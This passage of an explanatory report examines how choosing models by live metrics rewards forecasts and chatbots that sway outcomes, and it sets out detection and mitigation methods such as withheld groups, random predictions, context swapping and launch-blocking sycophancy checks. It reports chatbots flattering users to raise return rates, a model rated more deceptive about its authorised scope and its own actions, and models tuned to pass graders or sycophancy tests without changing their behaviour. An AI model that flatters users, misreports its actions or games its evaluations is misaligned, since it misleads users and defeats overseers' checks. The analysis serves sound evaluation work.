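| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers the common case of a new preventive treatment. If the treatment works, high-risk patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of that fall would lose a useful tool.

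*Calibration* is the other standard check. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted survival chance of 40% do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has changed no outcomes. Each group's prediction then equals its survival rate under both the old treatment policy and the new one, so the two rates are equal. This means that either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on its survival rate.

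In the radiotherapy example, the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours when only 25% of those patients survive, so a calibration check would catch the change that didn't show up in the AUC. But the check would also show a mismatch if the model had saved lives, or if the patients had changed for reasons unrelated to the model. It can also miss influence when one prediction covers many kinds of patient, because gains for some can cancel losses for others.

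Calibration after deployment means little without the earlier comparison. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. Repeated retraining could settle on a score of 30%, because that score prompts milder treatment, which leaves the risk at 30%. The score then matches the outcomes perfectly but badly understates the patient's risk without treatment.

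### Comparing outcomes between variants

An A/B test of forecasts usually records the outcomes already, so comparing outcome rates between variants takes little extra work. If the developer assigned cases at random and the rates differ by more than chance can explain, at least one variant changed the outcomes. Foresight can't produce such a difference, because predicting an event correctly doesn't make it more or less common.

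The comparison has to include every case in each group, not only the flagged ones. The bank's two credit models both have a hit rate of 45% among the applicants they flag. Suppose each model handles 1,000 random applicants and flags 100, and that 200 people in each group would default at the ordinary interest rate. Variant B's group has those 200 defaults, while variant A's has 215 because the higher interest rate pushes 15 more people into default. The default rates differ by 1.5 percentage points even though the hit rates are identical. By the standard sample-size rule, the bank would need about 11,700 applicants per variant for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

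Influence can be easier to detect than the advantage it brings. In the petrol example, the exaggerated forecast raises the shortage rate from 70% to 71.3%. A service would need about 18,700 events per forecast to detect that increase, but about 100,000 to detect the resulting gain in the Brier score.

Without random assignment, the comparison can badly mislead. Many hospitals use electronic alerts that tell doctors when a patient's blood tests show acute kidney injury. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) counts ten earlier studies without random assignment, seven of which reported better outcomes. Three randomised trials found less benefit and possibly some harm. Comparing outcomes before and after a launch can also mislead, because other policies and general trends change at the same time.

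Even in a randomized trial, an average can hide harm. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested the alerts on about 6,000 patients at six hospitals. According to the NHS's summary of the trial, 21.3% of patients in the alert group got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of the other patients. Those overall rates alone would suggest that the alerts did nothing, but Physician's Weekly reports that at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. Two hospitals are too few to show why the results differed, and these alerts detect existing injuries rather than forecast them.

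Influence can be hidden in the same way when forecasts push some events up and others down. Suppose the baseline shortage risk is 70% in half of the petrol service's cities and 30% in the other half, and one variant exaggerates in both directions, forecasting 76.7% and 23.3%. With the same strength of influence as before, shortages then happen 71.3% and 28.7% of the time. The overall rate is still 50%, the same as without any influence. To see the effect, the service has to compare shortage rates separately for high-risk and low-risk cities, grouping them by a measure of risk from before the test.

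It also helps to check whether people acted differently, because a forecast can hardly have influenced much if nobody did anything new. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025) reports a trial of an AI system that reads heart tracings. About 17% of patients had a heart ultrasound whether or not the AI was in use, and death rates were also about the same. A change in behaviour is weaker evidence that a forecast did influence outcomes. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies and found more dialysis and more consultations with kidney specialists among patients with alerts, but no fewer deaths.

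Comparing outcomes works only if they are separate. Two forecasts of the same election share one result, so there is nothing to compare. Car navigation has a milder version of this problem. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that navigation doesn't straightforwardly fit the model in which a prediction affects only its own outcome. A traffic service would do better to assign versions at random to whole cities.

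This test adds nothing for a chatbot scored on returning users, because the score already measures the outcome. The developer can instead vary one suspected cause of the difference, for example by randomly adding or removing praise in otherwise identical replies, and check whether return rates change.

### Withholding forecasts from a random group

Two variants that both raise the default rate by the same amount will show no difference in outcomes. Detecting that takes a group whose outcomes neither variant could affect. In a *withheld-output group*, the developer computes the forecasts for a random set of cases but shows them to nobody, and later checks them against what happened. Their accuracy there is foresight. (In shadow scoring, by contrast, people still see the live model's forecasts.)

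In the petrol example, the exaggerated forecast would lose to the honest one in the withheld cities, which would show that it had won through its influence. As in shadow scoring, about 1,500 events are enough to tell the two apart.

The bank could charge a random group of applicants the ordinary rate, whatever the models predict. In that group, variant A's hit rate would fall from 45% to 30%, while variant B's would stay at 45%. To detect variant A's drop, the bank would need about 160 flagged applicants in the group and as many outside it. At one flag per ten applicants, the group would need about 1,600 people, far fewer than the 11,700 per variant needed to compare overall default rates. The overall comparison needs more people because it includes the nine in ten applicants whom variant A didn't flag, and their outcomes add only noise.

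A medical trial measured both a model's foresight and its influence. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied a model that predicts death from heart tracings, with 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. For a randomly chosen group of patients, doctors received a report, with a warning if the risk was high. In the control group, patients the model rated high-risk died significantly more often than the rest, so the model had foresight. It also influenced outcomes, since 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the control group. Among high-risk patients, the alerts cut the rate of death by about 31%.

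As with crash warnings, a hospital that chose among such models by their accuracy in use would select against the ones that save lives.

Patients in the two groups shared the same doctors, though, and a doctor who receives alerts about some patients may start watching the others more closely, which would make the measured effect too small. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a related problem in a Wisconsin experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). A judge deciding whether to release arrested people before trial saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu argue that a judge who sees scores for only some cases might ignore them altogether to stay consistent.

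In one of their models, a judge follows the scores only if more than a certain share of past cases came with them. If that share is 60%, a trial that provides scores in half of the cases will show no influence, but a full launch will change many decisions. Economists deal with this by varying the share of cases with scores, for instance by giving some judges scores in 20% of cases and others in 80%. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a newer trial in Utah that also randomised algorithmic recommendations by case and kept defendants unaware of their assignment. This prevents defendants, but not judges, from reacting to the assignment.

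Withholding a useful forecast can harm people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues discuss a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Women in the withheld group would go without the score, and slightly more of them would develop the condition. But if the hospital retrained the score on women who had taken aspirin because of it, the new version would underestimate the risk for similar women. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore argue that it can be less ethical to go without a withheld group than to have one. They also prove that, under their assumptions, the total harm from using a withheld group grows only as the population to the power of two thirds, so a population eight times as large would suffer about four times the harm.

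*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of choosing which patients are treated without the model's predictions. A simple random sample is the fairest and most accurate, but seeking everyone's consent would probably bias it. Randomising whole hospitals lets doctors treat all their own patients alike, but care then differs between hospitals. Asking for volunteers respects people's choices but produces an unrepresentative group. To test for influence, a developer could ask for volunteers and then randomise among them. This keeps the comparison fair, though the result may not apply to people who declined.

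### Assigning predictions at random

A developer can also test whether outcomes respond to predictions before building or choosing a model. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) introduces a method for this called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). For each case, the developer tosses a coin to decide which of two predictions to issue and waits for the outcome. The developer then compares the two groups' outcome rates with a chi-squared test, a standard test for differences between proportions.

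The test needs a coin toss because borrowers whom a competent model labels risky will default more often than others even if nobody reads the label. A coin toss has no connection with a borrower's finances, so if default rates differ with the result of the toss, the predictions must have caused the difference.

If the outcome happens at rate $a$ under one prediction and at rate $b$ under the other, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

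$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2(a+b) - (a+b)^2}{2(a-b)^2}.$$

The number 3.841 is the value that the chi-squared statistic has to exceed for a significant result at the 5% level. The formula comes from calculating the statistic for perfectly average results and setting it equal to that threshold. Real results scatter around the average, so with $N$ cases per group the test misses a real effect about half the time. Raising the chance of detection to 80% takes roughly twice as many:

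| Outcome rates under the two predictions | Cases per group by the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 770 | 1,570 |
| 50% and 51% | 19,200 | 39,200 |
| 5% and 6% | 4,000 | 8,200 |

Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with a given number of cases. With 1,000 cases per group and outcomes near 50%, this includes any difference below about 4.4 percentage points. A test that finds no difference rules out only effects well above that size.

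To test the method on real data, Gower-Winter and Krempl used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion website that had shown some recommended items in random positions. They treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. Because clicks were rare and the men's effect was tiny, the method detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't a forecast, so the example shows how the method works more than it shows that forecasts change outcomes.

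Influence is much easier to measure if the developer chooses forecasts that are far apart than if it tests two similar variants. Suppose the petrol service publishes 60% in a random half of its cities and 80% in the rest. With $k = 0.2$, shortages happen 68% and 72% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this difference requires about 2,100 events per forecast, compared with 18,700 when the forecasts are 70% and 76.7%. Dividing the 4-point gap in outcomes by the 20-point gap in forecasts recovers $k$.

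OPAB doesn't show whether the winning variant benefited from influence, but an estimate of $k$ gives an upper bound on how much it could have. If $k$ were only 0.02, exaggeration could improve on the honest forecast's score by at most about 0.00002. Almost all of a 0.003 lead would then come from foresight or luck.

The method assumes that predictions affect all cases in roughly the same way. If labeling borrowers "risky" pushes some into default and makes others more careful with money, the default rates may match and the test will find nothing. It can also miss delayed effects. A bank that stops the test after three months will miss the loans that go bad in the second year, and a recommender's effect on its users' tastes may take just as long to appear.

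### When random predictions would do harm

Publishing 80% for a city whose true risk is 70% is a small deception, but in medicine the same experiment could mean telling doctors that randomly chosen patients are about to die. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If a model predicts a lower chance for stem-cell transplant patients, they lose access to the machine and their survival may get worse. ECMO might later improve enough to save them, but nobody would notice because the hospital no longer uses it on these patients. Randomizing the predictions would reveal the improvement only by denying some patients the machine at random.

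Existing records are weak evidence of whether a prediction foresaw an outcome or changed it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction, or whose doctors had no AI prediction. But doctors who override a prediction often have a reason, such as a patient who looks stronger than the data indicate. Deaths among untreated patients are also ambiguous, since some would have died even with treatment. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about, but the record of a death after doctors withheld treatment looks the same in both cases.

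If a model's influence may be subtle and random predictions would be costly or unethical, Gower-Winter and Krempl think it may be wrong to deploy the model at all unless some other method can detect its effects.

Randomising access to the model is usually the better alternative. In a *cluster trial*, some hospitals or doctors get the model and others don't, and researchers compare their patients' outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this the best test of whether a model is safe to use. A cluster trial keeps the groups more separate than randomising each doctor's patients, and nobody has to issue a false prediction. Chen and Oberst (2025) add in *Just Trial Once* that doctors would stop trusting a system that issued random alerts. A bank could also randomise only applicants near its cut-off, for whom either interest rate would be reasonable, though this would measure influence only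 on borderline cases.

Cluster trials are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new variant. Chen and Oberst show how to use data from one trial to estimate a range for a later model's effect. If the new model would raise an alert for a patient whom an earlier model also flagged, the trial shows roughly what happens next, allowing for how much doctors trust each model. If it would flag patients who never triggered an alert in the trial, the data can't show how they would fare after one. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several models in the original trial.

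*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) gets tighter limits by also using whether the new model's predictions would have been correct. The method assumes that a prediction can't change the right answer. That is reasonable for diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray, because the patient already has it or doesn't. For a forecast of default or death, the assumption would rule out the influence that the developer wants to detect.

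## How to change the selection process so that influence pays less

A developer can test for influence after a variant has won, and can also change the selection itself so that influence helps a variant less or the live score counts for less. Each change has a drawback, usually a loss of speed or of knowledge about how people use the product.

### Scoring without live influence

A variant can't affect events that are already over, or affect current ones through forecasts that nobody sees. A forecasting service can therefore score its variants on past events, or on hidden forecasts of current events, and then publish only the winner's forecasts. Scoring on past events gives results immediately, but the outcomes may be in a variant's training data, so the service has to use events that happened after that data was collected. Hidden forecasts avoid this problem, but the service can't score them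 until the outcomes are known.

The live forecast still influences the recorded events, and hidden scoring doesn't measure whether readers understand a forecast or use it sensibly.

The loss is greater for a chatbot, because stored conversations contain people's reactions to an older model's replies. A developer could use a model to predict the missing reactions, as Meta's team did for hearts. But such a model learns from real users' approval, so if users reward flattery, it will predict higher approval for flattering replies, and moving the test offline will do little good.

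Offline tests work better for behaviour that a developer can recognise without users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, includes forecasts of misaligned behaviour from a simulated deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. But the test conditions have to match the product. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares replies from chatbots' ordinary interfaces with replies from the default API, which software developers use. An offline test run through the API may measure more or less flattery than users get.

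A service that has to publish competing forecasts can score them all on the same outcomes. Weak influence then rarely decides the winner unless their scores are close. This option isn't available for return rates.

### Fewer decisions by the exposed metric

If a developer has to use a metric that variants can influence, it can base fewer selection decisions on that metric. The unit tests support this, since Krueger and colleagues saw more failures when populations were larger and selection was more frequent.

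Limiting the number of variants, without other changes, reduces improvements along with influence. With a correlation of 0.3 between influence and score, cutting the field from ten variants to two reduces the winner's expected lead in influence from 0.46 to 0.17 standard deviations, and its expected lead in score by the same proportion.

A better plan is to narrow the candidates with a different test first. Suppose a developer has 20 candidates, and that an offline test and the live score each correlate at 0.5 with a candidate's real quality. The live score also correlates at 0.3 with unwanted influence. Quality, influence and the offline test's errors are otherwise unrelated.

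| How the developer chooses | Expected lead in quality | Expected lead in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 on the live score | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Best two of 20 offline, then the better one live | about 1.05 | 0.17 |

The combined method does better on both counts, because two different measures assess quality better than one and the live score is used for only a small part of the selection. This advantage depends on the offline test not rewarding influence itself.

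Limits on selection also fail when the unwanted trait is common, because even a choice between two candidates can then easily launch a model that has it. A limit has to cover small experiments as well as major launches. At YouTube's pace of about a hundred experiments a week, a cap on major launches only would leave most of the selection in place.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the score alone and changes who gets the credit. In *context swapping*, several learners train in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move to a different copy after every step. With three learners, A, B and C, the rotation looks like this:

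| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | A | B | C |
| Step 2 | C | A | B |
| Step 3 | B | C | A |

If A makes copy 1 easier during step 1, C gets the benefit in step 2.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. An agent that cooperates with probability $c$, and faces the results of its own last choice, earns $\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)$ on average, so selection favours cooperation. With swapping, the last choice belongs to another agent, which cooperates with probability $c'$. The average reward becomes

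$$c' - \tfrac{1}{2}c - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Cooperating more now only lowers an agent's own reward, while the benefit goes to a competitor. Selection therefore favours defection, which is the intended behaviour in this test.

The method needs more learners than steps between rounds of selection. Otherwise, before the algorithm compares scores, a learner can return to a copy that it improved. The copies also mustn't affect each other.

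In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners without selection. It also worked on Q-learning, where none of the agents ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This may be because selection replaces losers with copies of winners, so an agent sometimes takes over an environment from its own copy, which is more likely among ten agents than among a thousand.

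Swapping failed in the simulated news site. When Krueger and colleagues combined it with population-based training, users changed about as fast and as far as they did without swapping. It seemed mainly to make recommenders without selection learn less well.

Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because its copies become different over time. A recommender whose remaining users like sport may move to a copy where most users like politics, and what it has learned is then wrong. The unit tests don't have this problem because the best action is the same in every copy.

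That explains the poorer learning better than it explains the continued change in users. With 20 recommenders and selection every ten steps, the rotation was long enough that a recommender shouldn't have profited from users it had shaped itself. Perhaps copying had made the recommenders so similar that each one inherited users shaped by a nearly identical recommender. Or perhaps much of the change wasn't a response to selection's reward for influence. The simulated users change whenever they see an article, so they would keep changing as a side effect even after swapping removed the incentive to influence them. If the second explanation is right, the news experiment is weaker evidence that selection rewards influence than it seemed before this result.

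### Moving users between variants

A chatbot company could apply the same idea by randomly assigning each user a variant every day, instead of once for the whole test. Suppose each conversation with variant A makes a user 1 percentage point more likely to return the next day and, by building a habit, half a point more likely to return on each later day. After seven days with A, the user is $1 + 6 \times 0.5 = 4$ points more likely to return. With daily reassignment, today's variant is unrelated to yesterday's, so the habit raises every variant's score equally and A's lead shrinks to 1 point.

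The remaining point may still come from flattery. If one compliment is enough to bring someone back tomorrow, the model that gave it still gets credit for the return, even if that person is reassigned afterwards. Reassignment also hides slow effects that the company wants, such as pupils returning to a tutoring chatbot because they are learning. And some users will dislike a chatbot whose personality changes overnight.

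Experimenters usually treat carry-over between periods as an error, but here it is useful because a variant's lasting influence carries over to its rivals too. Reassigning individuals has a practical advantage over switching the whole platform back and forth, which Brennan and colleagues note takes a lot of experimental traffic in a short time.

OpenAI found that a chatbot's stored memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. When two variants are tested on the same user, one may read notes from a conversation in which the other flattered the user, and start to flatter as well. The test will then understate the difference between the variants.

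### Measures that can block a launch

None of these changes stops a model from raising its return rate through immediate flattery. To guard against that, a developer needs to measure flattery separately and reject any candidate that exceeds a set limit, however well it scores otherwise. A sycophancy check of this kind ruled out one of the prompts for Ash, the mental-health chatbot.

The measure of influence has to be narrow enough to allow for good arguments, which also change people's minds. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences differs from adding an incentive to preserve them. A limit on any change in users' views would block chatbots that offer good arguments. It is safer to measure the means of influence, such as false agreement or unearned praise.

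Before the HH episode, the tests OpenAI used to block launches dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. In May 2025 it promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B results looked good.

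OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, improve its A/B experiments and give hands-on testing more weight. For some models it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try the candidate before launch. Volunteers aren't typical users, so their average rating would be a poor guide to everyone's. But HH's loudest critics weren't typical either, and a group like them might have caught the problem with HH before launch.

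The clearest later improvement is in measurement. For the GPT-5 launch in August 2025, OpenAI reported an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. It also measured sycophancy in real traffic from early A/B tests, where it had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The test of HH had no such measure. OpenAI reduced a behaviour it had begun to measure, but these figures don't show whether it ever rejected a model with favourable A/B results because of sycophancy.

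Other faults still reached users. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot to its standard safety tests for future releases. On a new set of test conversations, the August version of its default model gave acceptable replies about 51% of the time and the October version about 98%, according to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card. So the August version, released three months after the promise, had a weakness that the standard tests didn't yet cover.

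The less flattering model also had a commercial cost. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote in the "Code Orange" message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. OpenAI now lets customers choose a personality such as "friendly" or "candid", so each user makes part of the selection. When it announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found the newer model cold, although only 0.1% of users still used GPT-4o daily (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

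In September 2026 OpenAI did block a major model, cancelling the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), these covered authorised scope and the reporting of its own actions. Jackson (2026) notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the decision came just before the company's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

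So OpenAI will stop a launch even when that means a real sacrifice. But those evaluations tested how the model carries out tasks, not whether it flatters people, and there seems to be no public case of OpenAI rejecting a version for sycophancy after users preferred it in an A/B test. Users' impressions don't settle whether the sycophancy has gone. In September 2026 TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported complaints that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, but its journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise.

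The order of the checks may matter as much as the promise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, places alignment testing at the internal deployment stage. A model that fails there has no favourable A/B results yet to weigh against the failure, whereas HH already had them.

### When a blocking measure becomes a target

One objection is that a blocking measure only adds another score for selection to exploit. Variants that influence users in ways the measure doesn't detect will pass and keep winning A/B tests.

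Suppose 10% of candidates flatter users obviously, 10% flatter them subtly and 80% do neither. Either kind of flattery makes a candidate three times as likely to win and be launched. The blocking test detects all of the obvious flattery and none of the subtle kind.

| | Obvious flattery | Subtle flattery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of launches with no blocking test | 21% | 21% | 57% |
| The developer discards candidates that fail | 0% | 27% | 73% |
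| The developer adjusts failed candidates until they pass, and their flattery becomes subtle | 0% | 43% | 57% |

Discarding the models that fail makes subtle flattery more common among launched models, as the objection predicts, but it still cuts flattery overall from 43% to 27%. Adjusting the failed models instead does not reduce flattery, and the developer can no longer see the problem. The objection is therefore a strong argument against training on the blocking measure, but a weak one against having it.

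GPT-6.1 Astra is a borderline case. According to Jackson, OpenAI plans to build later models on the same base while working on the failings that stopped the release. That work could fix the cause of the failings, or it could just teach the next model to pass the tests. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the successor, released that November, is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one critic's impression, but AI graders also score many sycophancy tests, so a model with that skill could pass them without being any less sycophantic.

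A developer can make the measure harder to exploit by using several different kinds of tests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists benchmarks for separate forms of sycophancy. Some check whether a model gives in to users on factual questions, SYCON Bench measures how quickly it changes position under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT checks whether it excessively validates how users want to see themselves. A model could pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

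It also helps to hide at least one test from the engineers and AI agents who write the candidates, and to report only whether a candidate passed or failed. They could use detailed scores to learn which changes bring a candidate closer to the limit. The drawback is that honest mistakes take longer to fix, because the team doesn't know why its candidate failed.

### A long-term comparison group

Small increases in influence can each stay under a limit and still add up. To detect this, a developer can keep a random group of users on an old variant for many months while everyone else gets each new winning variant. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of all the launches, including habits that take longer to form than any single test lasts.

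The developer should compare outcomes that played no part in choosing the variants, such as users' wellbeing or whether they later regret the time they spent. The return rate is unsuitable because selection has been pushing it up. By the standard sample-size rule, detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in a wellbeing survey takes $16/0.05^2 = 6{,}400$ answers per group. The survey must include people who stopped using the product, because a chatbot that drives unhappy users away would otherwise seem to make its users happier.

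The group's members miss improvements, and the developer has to keep an ageing model running and safe. The developer also can't tell from a gap between the groups which launch caused it. And if the old variant already flatters people, as GG did, the comparison measures only what has changed since.

### Two teams choose a process

A small team that publishes forecasts of elections, strikes and bank failures might have about 500 questions resolving each year and several new forecasters to choose from. Hidden scoring would suit this team well because the candidates can forecast without readers and can all answer the same questions.

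Suppose one forecaster has a Brier score that is better than another's by 0.01 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. An 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster then takes about

$$\frac{8 \times 0.08^2}{0.01^2} \approx 510$$

questions, or one year's work. (The number is 8 instead of the usual 16 because each question gives a direct difference between the two.) The team should therefore choose once a year, not once a month.

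Part of the current forecaster's score could still come from events it influenced. The team can check this by leaving a random fifth of its questions unpublished. In the earlier example of a shortage with even odds, a published forecast of 100% had a Brier score of 0.20. The same forecast would score 0.50 on unpublished questions, and a few dozen questions would be enough to show the difference. Weaker influence would be harder to detect, but it would also be less likely to keep a bad forecaster in place. The team doesn't need context swapping or a long-term comparison group.

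The second team runs a chat assistant and has been launching the best of 20 candidates every month by return rate. It can't hide the replies or share the outcome. It can, however, let the return rate decide only four launches a year, each between two finalists from the offline tests, and use those tests alone in the other eight months. With the correlations from the earlier example, the yearly totals in standard deviations are:

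| Yearly plan | Gain in quality | Gain in unwanted influence |
|---|---|---|
| Return rate picks from 20 every month | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Return rate picks between two finalists four times a year | 11.7 | 0.7 |

The totals assume that every gain carries over and that the candidates never become more alike, so they are useful only for comparing the plans. They also depend heavily on the offline test's correlation with quality. If that correlation were 0.25 instead of 0.5, the gain in quality under the new plan would fall to about 6.4. The team would then give up more than two fifths of its progress to avoid the influence, and improving the offline test would help it more than anything else.

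In the four live tests, the team reassigns users at random each day and measures both return rates and sycophancy in the replies. It also keeps 1% of users on January's model until the end of the year, if that provides enough survey answers. Before each test, the team writes down how much sycophancy it will accept. If both finalists exceed that limit, it keeps the current model, whatever their return rates.
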